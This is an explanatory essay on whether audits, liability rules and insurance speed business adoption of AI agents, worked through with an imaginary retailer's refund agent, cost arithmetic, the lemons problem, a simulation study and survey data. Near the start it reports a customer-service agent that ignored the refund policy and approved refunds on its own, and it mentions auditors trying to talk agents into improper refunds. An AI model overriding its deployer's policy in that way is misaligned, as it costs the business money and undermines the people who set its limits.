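# Does Safety Assurance Speed the Adoption of AI? Audits, Liability and Insurance

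## What is the claim, and what do assurance, liability and insurance each do?

Safety assurance is evidence, checked by someone other than the seller, that an AI system meets stated safety requirements. Tests, audits and certificates all count. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Insurance moves the cost of a loss to another party in exchange for a fee. A number of insurers, policy researchers and AI companies argue that firms would deploy AI sooner, and for more serious work, if outsiders tested it, if it were clear who pays for errors, and if insurers covered the losses. This contradicts the common view that such measures restrain business. Opponents answer that the measures add cost and delay, or that firms are adopting AI well without them.

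An imaginary online retailer already uses AI to draft replies to customers. A software vendor now offers it an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own instead of only writing text. The agent would read each complaint, decide whether the customer deserves a refund, and send the money. The company that built the underlying model is the developer, and the retailer, which uses the model in its business, is the deployer.

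The retailer's managers have reason to be cautious. In a Digital Today article, Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own, and Noe Ramos of the software firm Agiloft warned that such systems can fail quietly and at scale. An agent that misapplies the policy may repeat the mistake with every customer, which would cost the firm more than the few refunds a clerk might get wrong. So before signing, the managers ask who has tested the agent, who pays if it makes a mistake, and whether their insurance covers the loss.

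The vendor's own demonstration is not an adequate test, because the vendor wants the sale. Assurance would mean having an outside tester try to talk the agent into refunds it should refuse and give the retailer the results. The retailer also needs a risk framework, which is a written method for identifying, measuring and controlling the risks of its AI systems. The framework might require a person to approve any refund above $200 and to review a sample of a hundred of the agent's decisions each week. A framework alone is not assurance, because a firm can have an elaborate one that nobody outside the firm has checked.

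By default, the loss falls on the retailer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers leaving businesses to pay when a chatbot invents an answer that sounds like company policy. Recovering the money from the developer is hard. Gregory Allen writes in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Under such terms, a retailer that paid $30,000 in fees in that period could recover at most $30,000, however much the agent gave away.

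Even the retailer's insurer may not know whether the policy covers the loss. The cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff explains in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) that many existing policies, including general liability and cyber insurance, cover many AI risks. Often they do so only because nobody thought to mention AI when drafting them, and some insurers are now adding clauses that exclude it. A policy may also cover only the retailer's own losses, such as money the agent wrongly pays out, or only claims by others, such as a customer who sues because the agent leaked their bank details.

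The table sets out the insurance terms that the rest of the discussion needs. The retailer's figures are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | The price of a policy | The retailer pays $20,000 a year for cover. |
| Limit | The most a policy will pay | A $1 million limit leaves the retailer to find $2 million of a $3 million loss. |
| Exclusion | A loss the policy will not pay for | A clause removes every claim that involves AI, so the agent's errors fall on the retailer. |
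| Silent cover | Cover that exists only because an older policy does not mention AI | A 2019 policy pays for mistakes in customer service, whoever or whatever makes them. |
| Affirmative cover | Cover whose wording expressly includes AI losses | The policy lists wrongful payments by an AI agent among the losses it covers. |
| Adverse selection | The riskiest customers are the keenest to buy, and the insurer cannot tell them apart | Retailers whose agents have already misfired rush to buy, and the careful ones find the price too high. |
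| Moral hazard | The insured takes less care because someone else will pay | Once it has cover, the retailer stops sampling the agent's decisions. |
| Correlated losses | Many losses from one cause at the same time | A faulty model update makes agents at thousands of retailers overpay in the same week. |
| Judgment-proof | Unable to pay for the harm one might cause, and so only partly deterred by liability | A vendor with $2 million in the bank is ruined equally by a $10 million claim and a $100 million one. |
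| Government backstop | A public promise to pay losses above what private insurers can carry | The state pays once losses from a single model failure pass $10 billion. |

### How each could feed the next

Liability creates much of the demand for insurance, because a firm that nobody can sue has little reason to insure against lawsuits. In commentary on a draft policy report, the Institute for Law & AI wrote, "Insurance likely will not work without liability." That is right for harm to outsiders, but less true of the retailer's own losses, which hurt the retailer whatever the courts do.

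Insurance in turn creates demand for assurance, because an insurer cannot price an agent's risk without seeing how the agent behaves. Kalinich (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich* that new AI endorsements (additions to a standard policy) typically tie the premium to documented controls such as validation protocols and audit trails. Underwriters, who decide what to insure and at what price, offer broader terms where those controls are strong. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a piece on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that insurers require a risk framework before they grant full cover.

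Assurance can also affect a firm's liability. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a firm from some liability if it meets a stated standard. A weaker version gives a certificate some weight as evidence in court. Connecticut has chosen the weaker version for a pilot of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems against safety goals that the law sets. If the retailer's agent had such a certificate, the retailer could use it as evidence in court, and its insurer would expect to pay out less often.

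Any of these links can fail. An insurer can skip the inspection and base its premiums on company size. A court can ignore the certificate. A retailer with good insurance and a good certificate may still decide against using AI because its clerks are cheap enough.

### Three versions of the claim

"Assurance speeds adoption" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

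The broadest version of the claim is that assurance brings in firms that would otherwise use no AI. This matches the definition of adoption in most official statistics, which usually count any use of AI by a firm. The example of the imaginary retailer cannot test this version because the retailer already drafts its replies with AI, so handing refunds to an agent would not change the statistic.

A narrower version of the claim concerns consequential deployment, the use of AI where an error can cause a large loss, such as an agent that moves money or advises patients. In this version, assurance matters because it persuades a retailer, for example, to let an agent pay refunds without a clerk's approval. Testing this requires data on what firms permit their AI systems to do, which is much scarcer than data on whether firms use AI at all.

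Another claim is that assurance shifts deployment toward safer systems. Suppose the retailer was going to buy a refund agent anyway, and a certificate led it to pick the better-tested of two. Total deployment would stay the same, but harm would fall. A lenient certificate might instead persuade more firms to deploy and make them less watchful, so deployment would rise with no gain in safety.

Separating the versions of the claim helps reconcile two of the advocates' figures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which some 60% of business leaders admitted they had deliberately slowed implementation because they feared errors and malfunctions. It also reports that company spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. These figures seem to conflict as evidence about adoption in general. They are consistent if firms spend freely on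 low-stakes uses while holding back on agents that can do damage, though neither figure shows that this happened.

### Who makes the claim, and what they sell

*Underwriting Superintelligence*, a July 2025 essay by the founders of the San Francisco start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), gives the most complete statement of the claim. It argues that standards, audits and insurance reinforce one another. Standards set out which safeguards vendors should build. Auditors test those safeguards by trying to make the AI agent fail, invent facts or leak data. Insurers have a financial reason to want reliable audits, because they pay for losses that a bad audit fails to anticipate, and the resulting claims show where the standard needs improvement. A vendor with a good audit gets better insurance terms and can show both the certificate and the policy to nervous customers.

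Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that vendors need insurance to win contracts with large firms, and need to adopt the insurer's safeguards to get insurance. Their evidence is Microsoft's promise in late 2023 to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims. Within months OpenAI, Adobe and others were offering similar protection, which is a sign that vendors thought buyers cared about it. But copyright is only one kind of loss, and we can't tell how many customers would have bought the tools without the promise. The episode is better evidence about competition between vendors than about the speed of adoption.

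AIUC sells all three parts of the package. When it launched with $15 million from investors, its chief executive, Rune Kvist, forecast a $500 billion market for AI agent insurance by 2030, according to Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*

Allen, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a "virtuous circle" in which firms adopt good practices to earn lower premiums, the practices become standard and therefore cheap, and more firms then use the safer technology. Allen also makes a much stronger claim, that for many and perhaps most businesses an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited". The main example is from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil terminals require insurance, so the tankers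 could not unload.

The tanker example shows how strong the effect can be when someone at the dock checks for proof of insurance. Nobody checks the retailer's insurance before it switches on a refund agent. The closest equivalent is a customer or lender who requires proof of insurance in a contract. Allen notes that business customers routinely require it of suppliers, so the vendor is more like the tanker than the retailer is. Allen also accepts that most current policies are understood to cover AI, so the predicted slowdown depends on what insurers exclude at future renewals.

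Kalinich, who works for the insurance broker Aon, made the broad claim about adoption in the 2025 testimony, telling senators that where AI governance is "appropriately robust", "growth and adoption are stronger and faster". Kalinich cited the history of risk management in earlier technologies but gave no figures comparing well-governed firms with others. Even if the pattern holds, adoption could be causing better governance, since firms that use a lot of AI have more reason to build a governance programme.

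Aon makes money by arranging insurance and advising on risk, and the testimony names several of its products. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the IVO idea, funded the CSIS report, which recommends that governments license IVOs. Kalinich, Fathom's Bri Treece, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write AIUC's 2026 report. Allen draws on that report and quotes Kalinich repeatedly. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but agreement among these documents should count for less than agreement among independent sources.

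### The rival views

One competing view is that assurance costs more than it saves. The retailer pays for the audit and keeps paying clerks during the weeks it takes. The consultancy BCG raised this worry in *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026), asking whether governments have become so cautious in assessing AI risk that they delay improvements to services. Liability can be expensive for a different reason. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld observes, in an abstract that LexBlog posted, that many injured people already have health insurance or similar cover. If businesses must pay for AI injuries regardless of fault, they buy liability insurance against the same losses, and customers pay for the duplication through higher prices. His argument is about strict liability, so it does not apply to voluntary audits.

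The other rival view is that firms adopt AI anyway. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, writes that companies have so far acted as if the benefits outweigh the risks, and cites a McKinsey finding that 92% of companies planned to invest more in generative AI over three years. According to Allen's CSIS report, large deployers routinely accept liability terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other vendor, because the alternative is to go without frontier AI. But Riedenstein thinks that if insurers withdraw, adoption might slow until clearer safety standards reassure both insurers and firms.

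Other skeptics accept that insurance will spread but deny that it will make AI safer. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect insurers to set premiums by a firm's size and industry, as they say most cyber insurers do, because inspecting each AI system costs too much and requires expertise that most insurers lack. A careful retailer and a careless one of the same size would then pay the same premium. If they are right, insurance could still make the retailer willing to deploy its refund agent, but it would not lead to safer systems by rewarding the better-tested product with a lower premium. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that IVOs have a related problem because developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, who would then have a reason to be lenient.

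Cristian Trout of AIUC has replied to Schwarcz and Wolff that even crude premiums do some good. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that premiums still rise with the scale of a company's activity, so they would "help put brakes on the AI industry's race to the bottom". That is a reasonable answer on safety, but it is in tension with the promise of faster adoption. Trout has developers in mind, and the promise is mostly about their customers. But if developers pass on a premium that grows with use, the retailer will pay more for the refund agent.

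## How could an audit or an insurance policy change a firm's decision to deploy AI?

Before it hands refunds to an AI agent, the retailer has to compare what the agent will save with what it might lose. In the simplest version, a firm deploys an AI system if

B > p × L + C

Here B is the yearly benefit, p is the firm's estimate of the chance of a serious failure in a given year, L is what that failure would cost the firm, and C is the yearly cost of audits and insurance. The expected loss, p × L, is the average yearly cost of failures over a very long run.

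To keep the numbers round, suppose the imaginary retailer is a much bigger company. The agent would save it $1 million a year in clerks' time. A serious failure, such as weeks of wrongful refunds that nobody notices, would cost $20 million. The managers have little evidence about the agent and guess that the chance of such a failure is 6%. The expected loss of $1.2 million is more than the benefit, so they decide not to deploy the agent.

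Now an outside auditor charges $0.1 million and puts the chance at 2%. The expected loss falls to $0.4 million, and deployment leaves the retailer $0.5 million a year better off. The audit has changed only the managers' estimate of the agent's risk.

Insurance changes who pays L. Suppose an insurer accepts the auditor's figure and charges 1.5 times the expected loss, to cover its own costs and profit. The premium is $0.6 million. After the audit fee the retailer keeps $0.3 million, which is less on average than it would keep without the policy, but it no longer faces a $20 million loss. (This assumes that the policy pays the whole loss, which real policies often don't.)

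The table sets these cases beside three others that go the opposite way.

| Case | Yearly benefit | Chance of failure | Expected loss the firm bears | Audit fee and premium | Left over if it deploys | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit, no insurance | $1m | 6% | $1.2m | none | –$0.2m | Decline |
| Audit finds low risk | $1m | 2% | $0.4m | $0.1m | $0.5m | Deploy |
| Same audit, plus a policy | $1m | 2% | none | $0.7m | $0.3m | Deploy |
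| Policy from an insurer that assumes 6% | $1m | 6% | none | $1.8m | –$0.8m | Decline |
| Audit finds high risk | $1m | 7% | $1.4m | $0.1m | –$0.5m | Decline |
| Compulsory audit, small project | $0.45m | 2% | $0.4m | $0.1m | –$0.05m | Decline |

The managers would deploy the agent only if they put the yearly chance of losing $20 million below 5%, because at 5% the average loss equals what the agent saves. An audit that lowers their estimate from 6% to 5.5% wouldn't change their decision, and neither would an excellent audit that they don't believe. If they gave the auditor's 2% a quarter of the weight and their own 6% the rest, they would arrive at 5% and gain nothing on average by deploying. They might have good reason to doubt the auditor's figure, because a 2% yearly chance means about one failure in fifty years of use. No auditor can observe the agent for that long, so the figure has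 to come from stress tests and judgment.

The retailer could also reduce the loss itself. If a cap on daily refunds halved the worst-case loss to $10 million, the expected loss at a 6% chance would fall to $0.6 million. The managers would then deploy without an audit or a policy, as long as the cap cost less than $0.4 million a year. So a firm with a sound risk framework can deploy quickly without buying assurance.

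### When an audit stops a deployment

Suppose the managers had confidently guessed 3% and were about to sign. An audit that finds 7% raises the expected loss to $1.4 million, so they stop. Adoption falls, as it should, because the retailer has paid $0.1 million to avoid a project that would have lost $0.4 million a year on average.

Managers have to pay for an audit before they know its result. Suppose a firm would gain $1 million from deploying an AI agent that could cause a $20 million loss, and its managers think the chance of that loss is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. Without an audit, they would use the average of 6% and decline to deploy, because the expected loss of $1.2 million exceeds the benefit. With an audit, they have an even chance of learning that the risk is 2%, in which case they deploy for an expected gain of $0.6 million. Otherwise, they don't deploy. The audit is therefore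 worth $0.3 million on average, or $0.2 million after the fee.

The second firm thinks its agent is equally likely to be a 1% or an 8% system. The average is 4.5%, so without an audit it would deploy and expect to gain $0.1 million. With an audit, it deploys only if the agent turns out to be a 1% system, and it expects to gain $0.3 million after the fee, so the audit is again worth $0.2 million. But among many firms like the first, audits raise the share that deploy from none to half, while among many like the second, they cut it from all to half. Whether audits speed adoption therefore depends on what firms would have done without them. If most firms are already inclined to deploy, honest audits will slow adoption while making the firms richer.

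A compulsory audit can do harm even when its finding is favourable. A firm whose agent would save only $0.45 million a year, and which already believes, correctly, that the risk is 2%, expects to gain $0.05 million. If it must by law buy a $0.1 million audit first, the project loses money, and the firm drops it without having learned anything. This is the opponents' complaint about cost, and it applies mostly to small projects because the fee does not shrink with the benefit.

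If one audit were good for three years, the fee would come to about $33,000 a year and the firm would go ahead. But Trout and colleagues expect a policyholder's risk to shift materially between renewals as it changes its systems and safeguards, so a three-year audit would be hard to arrange for AI agents. Dropping the project could still be better for society, because L counts only what the firm itself pays. If the same failure would also cost customers $10 million that they could never recover, the total expected loss would be $0.6 million, more than the project saves.

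### Why a firm would pay more than its expected loss

The insurance costs $0.6 million a year and covers an expected loss of $0.4 million, so the retailer would buy it only to make its profit more predictable. After the audit, the uninsured retailer makes $0.9 million in 98 years out of 100 and loses $19.1 million in each of the other two. The insured retailer makes $0.3 million every year.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use a standard formula for this trade-off:

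Risk-adjusted value = E(X) – λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, the standard deviation σ(X) measures how far returns tend to stray from that average, and λ measures how much the firm dislikes that variation. E(X) is $0.5 million and σ(X) is $2.8 million for the uninsured retailer, while E(X) is $0.3 million and σ(X) is zero for the insured one.

With these numbers, the retailer deploys and skips the insurance if λ is below about 0.07. If λ is between 0.07 and 0.18, it prefers to have the policy but would deploy without it. If λ is above 0.18, it deploys only with the policy. Counting the firms that buy AI insurance will therefore overstate its effect on adoption, because some buyers would have deployed without it. Insurance is most likely to change the decision of a firm that a $20 million loss would bankrupt, and it may hardly matter to a very large company.

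Tomei and colleagues add that firms tend to underestimate λ or σ(X) during periods of AI hype. A firm that does so deploys AI without insurance. This fits the rival view that businesses are adopting AI without waiting for assurance, though it doesn't mean they are wise to do so.

### The market for lemons

The example so far assumes that the insurer knows this agent's risk is 2%. If the insurer can't tell agents apart and prices them all at 6%, the premium is $1.8 million, and no firm with a $1 million benefit will buy. With the same mark-up, the premium falls to $1 million or less only if the insurer puts the risk at 3.3% or lower.

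In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof (1970) used the example of used cars to explain how this kind of ignorance can destroy a market. The owner knows whether a car is good or a "lemon", but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them.

In Akerlof's numerical version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is therefore worth more to a buyer than to its owner, yet none sells. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality 0 to 1, which average 0.5. A buyer values the average car at 0.75 and won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners withdraw the best of the remaining cars, the average falls to 0.375, and a buyer will pay only about 0.56. The same thing happens at every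 lower price.

Akerlof also applied the argument to insurance. As the price of medical insurance for older people rises, healthy people drop out and those most sure they will need it stay, which pushes the price up again. In a 1956 American survey that Akerlof cites, hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. Trout and colleagues see a high risk of the same adverse selection in AI insurance unless insurers learn to tell careful firms from careless ones.

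In a lemons market for AI agents, the vendor of a 2% agent and the vendor of a 10% agent would charge the same price and face equally suspicious customers, so the careful vendor would gain nothing from its care. But this argument applies only if the seller knows more than the buyer. Akerlof shows that trade goes ahead when both sides are equally uncertain, because the price then reflects average quality. Vendors of AI agents may not know how often their products fail badly, since such failures are rare and depend on how each customer uses the agent. If they don't know, the retailer's reluctance is ordinary caution about an unknown risk. An audit would still help by giving both sides new information, but it would not reveal anything the vendor already knew.

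Akerlof lists several remedies that markets have developed. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets customers punish bad quality by not buying that brand again. Licences and diplomas certify a level of skill, which is roughly what an AI audit certificate would do.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to such information. In the experiment, 330 people each made thirty decisions about whether hotel reviews were genuine, whether skin images showed cancer and whether to approve loans. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time. Some participants saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons.

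How useful such a label is depends on how many of the systems are lemons. When three of the ten systems were lemons, seven of the eight with high labels were good, but when nine were lemons, only one of the four with high labels was good. With six lemons, the label should have led participants to delegate instead of answering alone. Compared with answering alone, delegating blindly lost them an average of 3 coins per decision, while picking a system with a high label gained them 3. Participants did avoid more lemons and earn more with the label, but how often they delegated did not change significantly.

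In the market with nine lemons, participants with full information could identify the one good system with certainty. They delegated more than participants who saw no information, but still only 57.7% of decisions. By the rule at the start of this section, almost all of them should have delegated nearly everything. These were individuals playing for small sums, and a firm with a finance department may rely more on calculation. Still, the labels mostly changed which system people chose, which is reason for caution about the rule's prediction that better information will bring in reluctant users.

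### Why a policy might be more convincing than a certificate

An auditor who wrongly passes a dangerous agent keeps the $0.1 million fee, but an insurer that makes the same mistake can expect to lose money. If the insurer charges $0.6 million a year because it believes the risk is 2%, and the risk is really 6%, it will pay out $1.2 million a year on average and lose $0.6 million. Its willingness to sell at that price is therefore evidence that it believes the agent is fairly safe. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a seller of both audits and insurance, make this argument for AI.

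The idea that insurance can signal quality is much older than AI. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), a paper on certifying and insuring against dependence on AI, cites Thakor's 1982 finding that insurance on debt can be a believable signal of a borrower's quality when the guarantor gathers its own information, and Grace and Rebello's 1993 finding that a company can signal good private news to its investors by buying more cover. A weakness of certificates is that a certifier with a monopoly reveals only whether a product meets a minimum standard, as Lizzeri showed in 1999. Agents with failure rates of 2% and 4% might get the same certificate, but an insurer that priced each one properly would charge twice as much for the second.

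An insurance policy is most useful as a signal when the vendor buys it and shows it to customers. A start-up with $2 million in the bank can't credibly guarantee customers against a $20 million loss, but an insurer can. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes such an insurer as providing independent quality assurance to business customers, who may find it hard to foresee what a widely deployed AI system will do.

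The same paper notes that the products on sale so far cover only small and medium accidents. This makes a policy a much weaker signal of safety. Suppose the policy on the retailer's agent had a limit of $1 million. An insurer that mistook a 6% risk for a 2% one would then pay an extra $40,000 a year on average, hardly enough to justify a careful inspection. The managers would learn something about how the insurer views the risk of a $1 million loss, but very little about the $20 million loss that worries them.

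An insurer may also act in good faith without knowing how risky an agent is. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on AI and legal responsibility, points to cyber insurance, where insurers sent out increasingly detailed questionnaires and still struggled to work out which security controls reduced risk most. A single mispriced policy can also take years to detect, because an agent with a 6% yearly risk has an 83% chance of going three years without a serious failure. An insurer with a hundred such policies would notice sooner, since it would face about six claims a year instead of the two it expected. But those claims would only help it correct its average price, and it can profit on the whole group while badly misjudging the retailer's agent. If it sets premiums by company size, as Schwarcz and Wolff expect, the price carries no information about the agent.

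Competition among insurers can also weaken the signal. Trout and colleagues warn that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, may tolerate lax standards among the insurers they back, allowing them to compete by lowering those standards further. A customer who sees a cheap policy can't easily tell whether the insurer priced it low because it found the product safe or because it wanted market share.

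### A simulated market with and without insurance

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy to test how insurance would affect AI adoption. The simulation has 300 firms in 11 industries, four AI vendors, four private insurers and an insurer of last resort. Over 300 simulated days, the firms decide whether to adopt AI, which vendor to use, whether to insure and whether to quit. A small open language model, Qwen3-8B, generates these decisions and the bargaining.

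The losses in the simulation come from mistakes that AI agents actually made. The agents carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as updating records and clearing out old files, and a program found errors in 5,796 of them. A formula assigned a monetary loss to the errors. The simulation then ran three times with insurance and three times without, using the same firms and errors in both versions.

With insurance, an average of 84.4% of the simulated firms were using AI at the end of a run, against 75.0% without it. Bankruptcies averaged 1.33 with insurance and 4.33 without. The final gap in adoption was 5.9, 13.4 and 8.9 percentage points in the three pairs of runs. Averaged over the whole period, the gaps were 26 to 30 points, so insurance mostly made firms adopt earlier. Like the retailer, the firms paid for the insurance, with $7.8 million in premiums against $4.7 million in claims.

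Part of this result follows directly from the researchers' assumptions. A simulated firm adopts AI only if the language model's score for adoption clears a threshold, which the researchers' formula lowers slightly when insurance is available. The formula also gives neighbouring firms' use of AI a fifth less weight when there is no insurance, and this discount shrinks as insured neighbours and paid claims accumulate. The effect of payouts on cash and bankruptcies comes more from the simulation itself, but the paper doesn't separate it from the effect of these assumptions.

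The simulation also leaves out most of what could go wrong with insurance. It holds moral hazard and adverse selection constant, so insured firms never become careless and risky firms are no more eager to buy insurance than safe ones. The program pays valid claims before it checks whether a firm is bankrupt. No single fault hits all of one vendor's customers at once. Insurers set prices using the same vendor risk figures that the program uses to generate losses, so they never face the lemons problem. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the work a proof of concept.

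Fourteen sensitivity tests each changed one assumption in one pair of runs. Insurance raised final adoption every time, by between 3.9 and 12.6 points, but only the direction of the effect looks stable. The gap was 5.9 points in the unaltered pair and rose above 12 with either a sparser or a denser network of firms. Stronger insurance protection produced a smaller gap than weaker protection, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that protection drives adoption. The tests also changed the price of insurance by only about 10% either way, whereas in the retailer's case an insurer that can't recognise a 2% agent charges three times as much.

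Another comparison replaced the language model with fixed rules while keeping insurance on sale. Adoption ended at 75.8%, with an average of 4.67 bankruptcies, close to the results for the language-model firms that had no insurance. Only 41% of the rule-following firms had a policy at the end, against 82% when the language model decided. The paper reports no uninsured run with the rule-following firms, so the effect of insurance on them is unknown. But the headline result clearly depends heavily on how readily Qwen3-8B buys insurance, and nobody has shown that real managers would buy it as readily.

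## Are firms holding back on AI because of risk, legal doubt or missing insurance?

In official surveys on why firms don't use AI, European firms mostly cite missing expertise and unclear law, while American firms mostly say that AI has no application in their business. Much of this difference arises because the statisticians surveyed different groups of firms.

### The European figures and their denominators

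Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, surveyed about 157,000 companies with at least ten employees in 2025, according to AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026). It found that 20% used at least one AI technology, another 11.1% had considered AI but were not using it, and the other 69% or so had never considered it. The published reasons for not using AI come only from the 11.1%. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026) relies on the same 2025 survey.

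*Why companies that considered AI decided against it* takes its reasons from Eurostat's database. It comes from the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. The table adds the cost figure from AI World. Except for the expertise figure, the last column is the middle column multiplied by 11.1%.

| Reason for not using AI, EU, 2025 | Share of firms that considered AI but don't use it | Share of all firms |
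|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.3% | 7.8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | about 6.0% |
| Data protection and privacy | 52.7% | about 5.9% |
| Cost too high | 38.4% | about 4.3% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 17.8% | about 2.0% |

Both columns are correct, but quoting "more than half of firms" without saying which group of firms it refers to overstates how common legal doubt is by a factor of about nine.

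A third figure, about 7.5%, has also appeared in the press. Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* gives it as the share of all medium-sized firms (50 to 249 employees) that cited unclear legal consequences. The share was slightly higher for large firms, at 8.1%, but this seems to be because more of them had considered AI and held off, not because those firms were more worried about the law. Lack of expertise was a reason for 10.3% of all large firms and for 65.1% of the large firms that had considered AI and held off, so about 16% of large firms had considered it and held off. Roughly half of those cited legal doubt, and the same calculation gives about half for medium-sized firms.

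The broadest version of the claim is that assurance brings in firms that would otherwise use no AI. These numbers put a rough ceiling on how many such firms clearer law could bring in. If every firm that cited legal doubt started using AI, adoption would rise from 20% to 26%. But firms could give several reasons, and many did. More than 70% of the firms that had considered AI cited a lack of expertise. If that lack is enough to stop a firm, clearer law alone would bring in at most about 3% of all firms. The ceiling is only rough, because some of the 69% that had never considered AI may have been put off by hearing it was legally risky. It also leaves out firms that already use AI and might use it for more.

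Firms that cite unclear legal consequences could mean either that they don't know who pays when the AI makes a mistake or that they don't know whether the law allows the use at all. The AI Council at BCCI interprets the answer in the second way. Insurance would help with the first worry, but it would not settle whether a retailer may lawfully give a chatbot its customers' complaints.

### Why American firms give a different answer

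The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports that the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. From November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau also asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months for their reasons.

Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports why firms in that state were not using AI. About 63% of these firms considered AI not applicable to their business. Roughly 22% cited a lack of knowledge about AI, and about the same share cited privacy or security. Only 7% cited cost and 6% a lack of skilled workers. Firms could choose more than one reason. North Carolina is reasonably representative of the country here. According to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina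 Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the state's rate of AI use is within about a percentage point of the national rate, and 56.4% of its firms have no plans to use AI, compared with 56.2% nationally.

Irrelevance is the most common reason in the American list, while "not useful" comes last of the five reasons in the European table. The European filter probably explains the difference. It leaves out a builder who has never seen any point in AI, whereas the Census Bureau asks such a builder, who chooses "not applicable". If Eurostat also published reasons for the 69%, irrelevance might come first there too.

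The filter also makes American worries look smaller than they are. About 22% of the 56% with no plans is 12% of all North Carolina firms, roughly twice the European share that cites data protection. (The American survey includes very small firms and the European one doesn't, so this comparison is loose.)

A bigger gap in the Bureau's figures is that the published reasons cover only firms that had decided against using AI. Nationally, another 22.2% of firms did not know whether they would be using it in six months. Undecided managers are the ones an audit or an insurance policy is most likely to sway, but the Bureau did not ask them what they were waiting for. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) also reports a response rate of only around 10%. With about 117,000 replies, random error in the national figures is small, but they would still be biased if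 firms that care about AI were more likely to respond.

*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, analyses a December 2025 European Central Bank (ECB) survey of 5,067 firms. The survey came closer to asking undecided firms, because it asked both non-users and limited users for their two main reasons for not using AI or not using it more. The most common reason was a lack of AI skills (25%), followed by data, privacy and ethical concerns (19%), incompatibility with existing systems (19%), AI not being useful (16%), distrust of the results (13%) and costs exceeding the benefits (9%). These shares add up to about 100% even though each firm could name two reasons, so they are probably shares of answers rather than of firms, and the share of firms with each worry may be higher.

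Apart from "don't know", those six reasons were the only options. Managers had no option to choose if they were holding back because their firm's insurer had excluded AI or because they feared a lawsuit. The official surveys therefore can't show that missing insurance is unimportant. They do show that several other obstacles are common, and that an insurer can do little about most of them.

### Surveys of people who want insurance

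The Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, surveyed 600 business insurance buyers. Over 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more to get it. The association's members have an interest in this result, though it could still be right. The respondents' job is to buy insurance, so they had little reason to say a new risk shouldn't be insured.

The more serious problem is that firms may want cover without holding back on AI until they get it. Firms that already use AI widely have the most to lose, and so the most reason to want a policy. The 90% could come entirely from firms that had already deployed AI, or entirely from firms that were refusing to. To find out whether missing insurance is holding firms back, the association would need to ask what they had declined to deploy and whether they would go ahead if they had cover.

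The willingness to pay is also modest. Suppose the small online retailer pays $20,000 a year for a policy with a $1 million limit. Paying 10% more would add $2,000. If the insurer charges 1.5 times the expected loss, as in the earlier example, $2,000 is enough to cover a risk of about one in 750 per year that the agent causes a $1 million claim. An insurer that thought the risk was 2% would want $30,000. Some buyers would no doubt pay much more than 10%, but knowing that a buyer would pay at least 10% more is little help in predicting whether they would buy at the price an insurer would ask.

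The other popular figure comes from Trout and colleagues, who report that about 60% of business leaders had slowed AI implementation for fear of errors. This bears more directly on the claim because it concerns something firms did. But the figure is second-hand, and how much weight it deserves depends on who was surveyed and who paid for the survey.

Even at face value, the 60% covers very different decisions. It would include both a retailer that delays its refund agent by three weeks to fix a bug and one that abandons the project. The short delay is ordinary good management, and an outside audit might lengthen it. The figure is also compatible with the ECB's much lower 13% for distrust of results, since a leader can slow one project because of errors and still see a shortage of skilled staff as the main obstacle. I take the 60% as a sign that fear of errors affects the timing of many projects,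 which is some support for audits and rather less for insurance.

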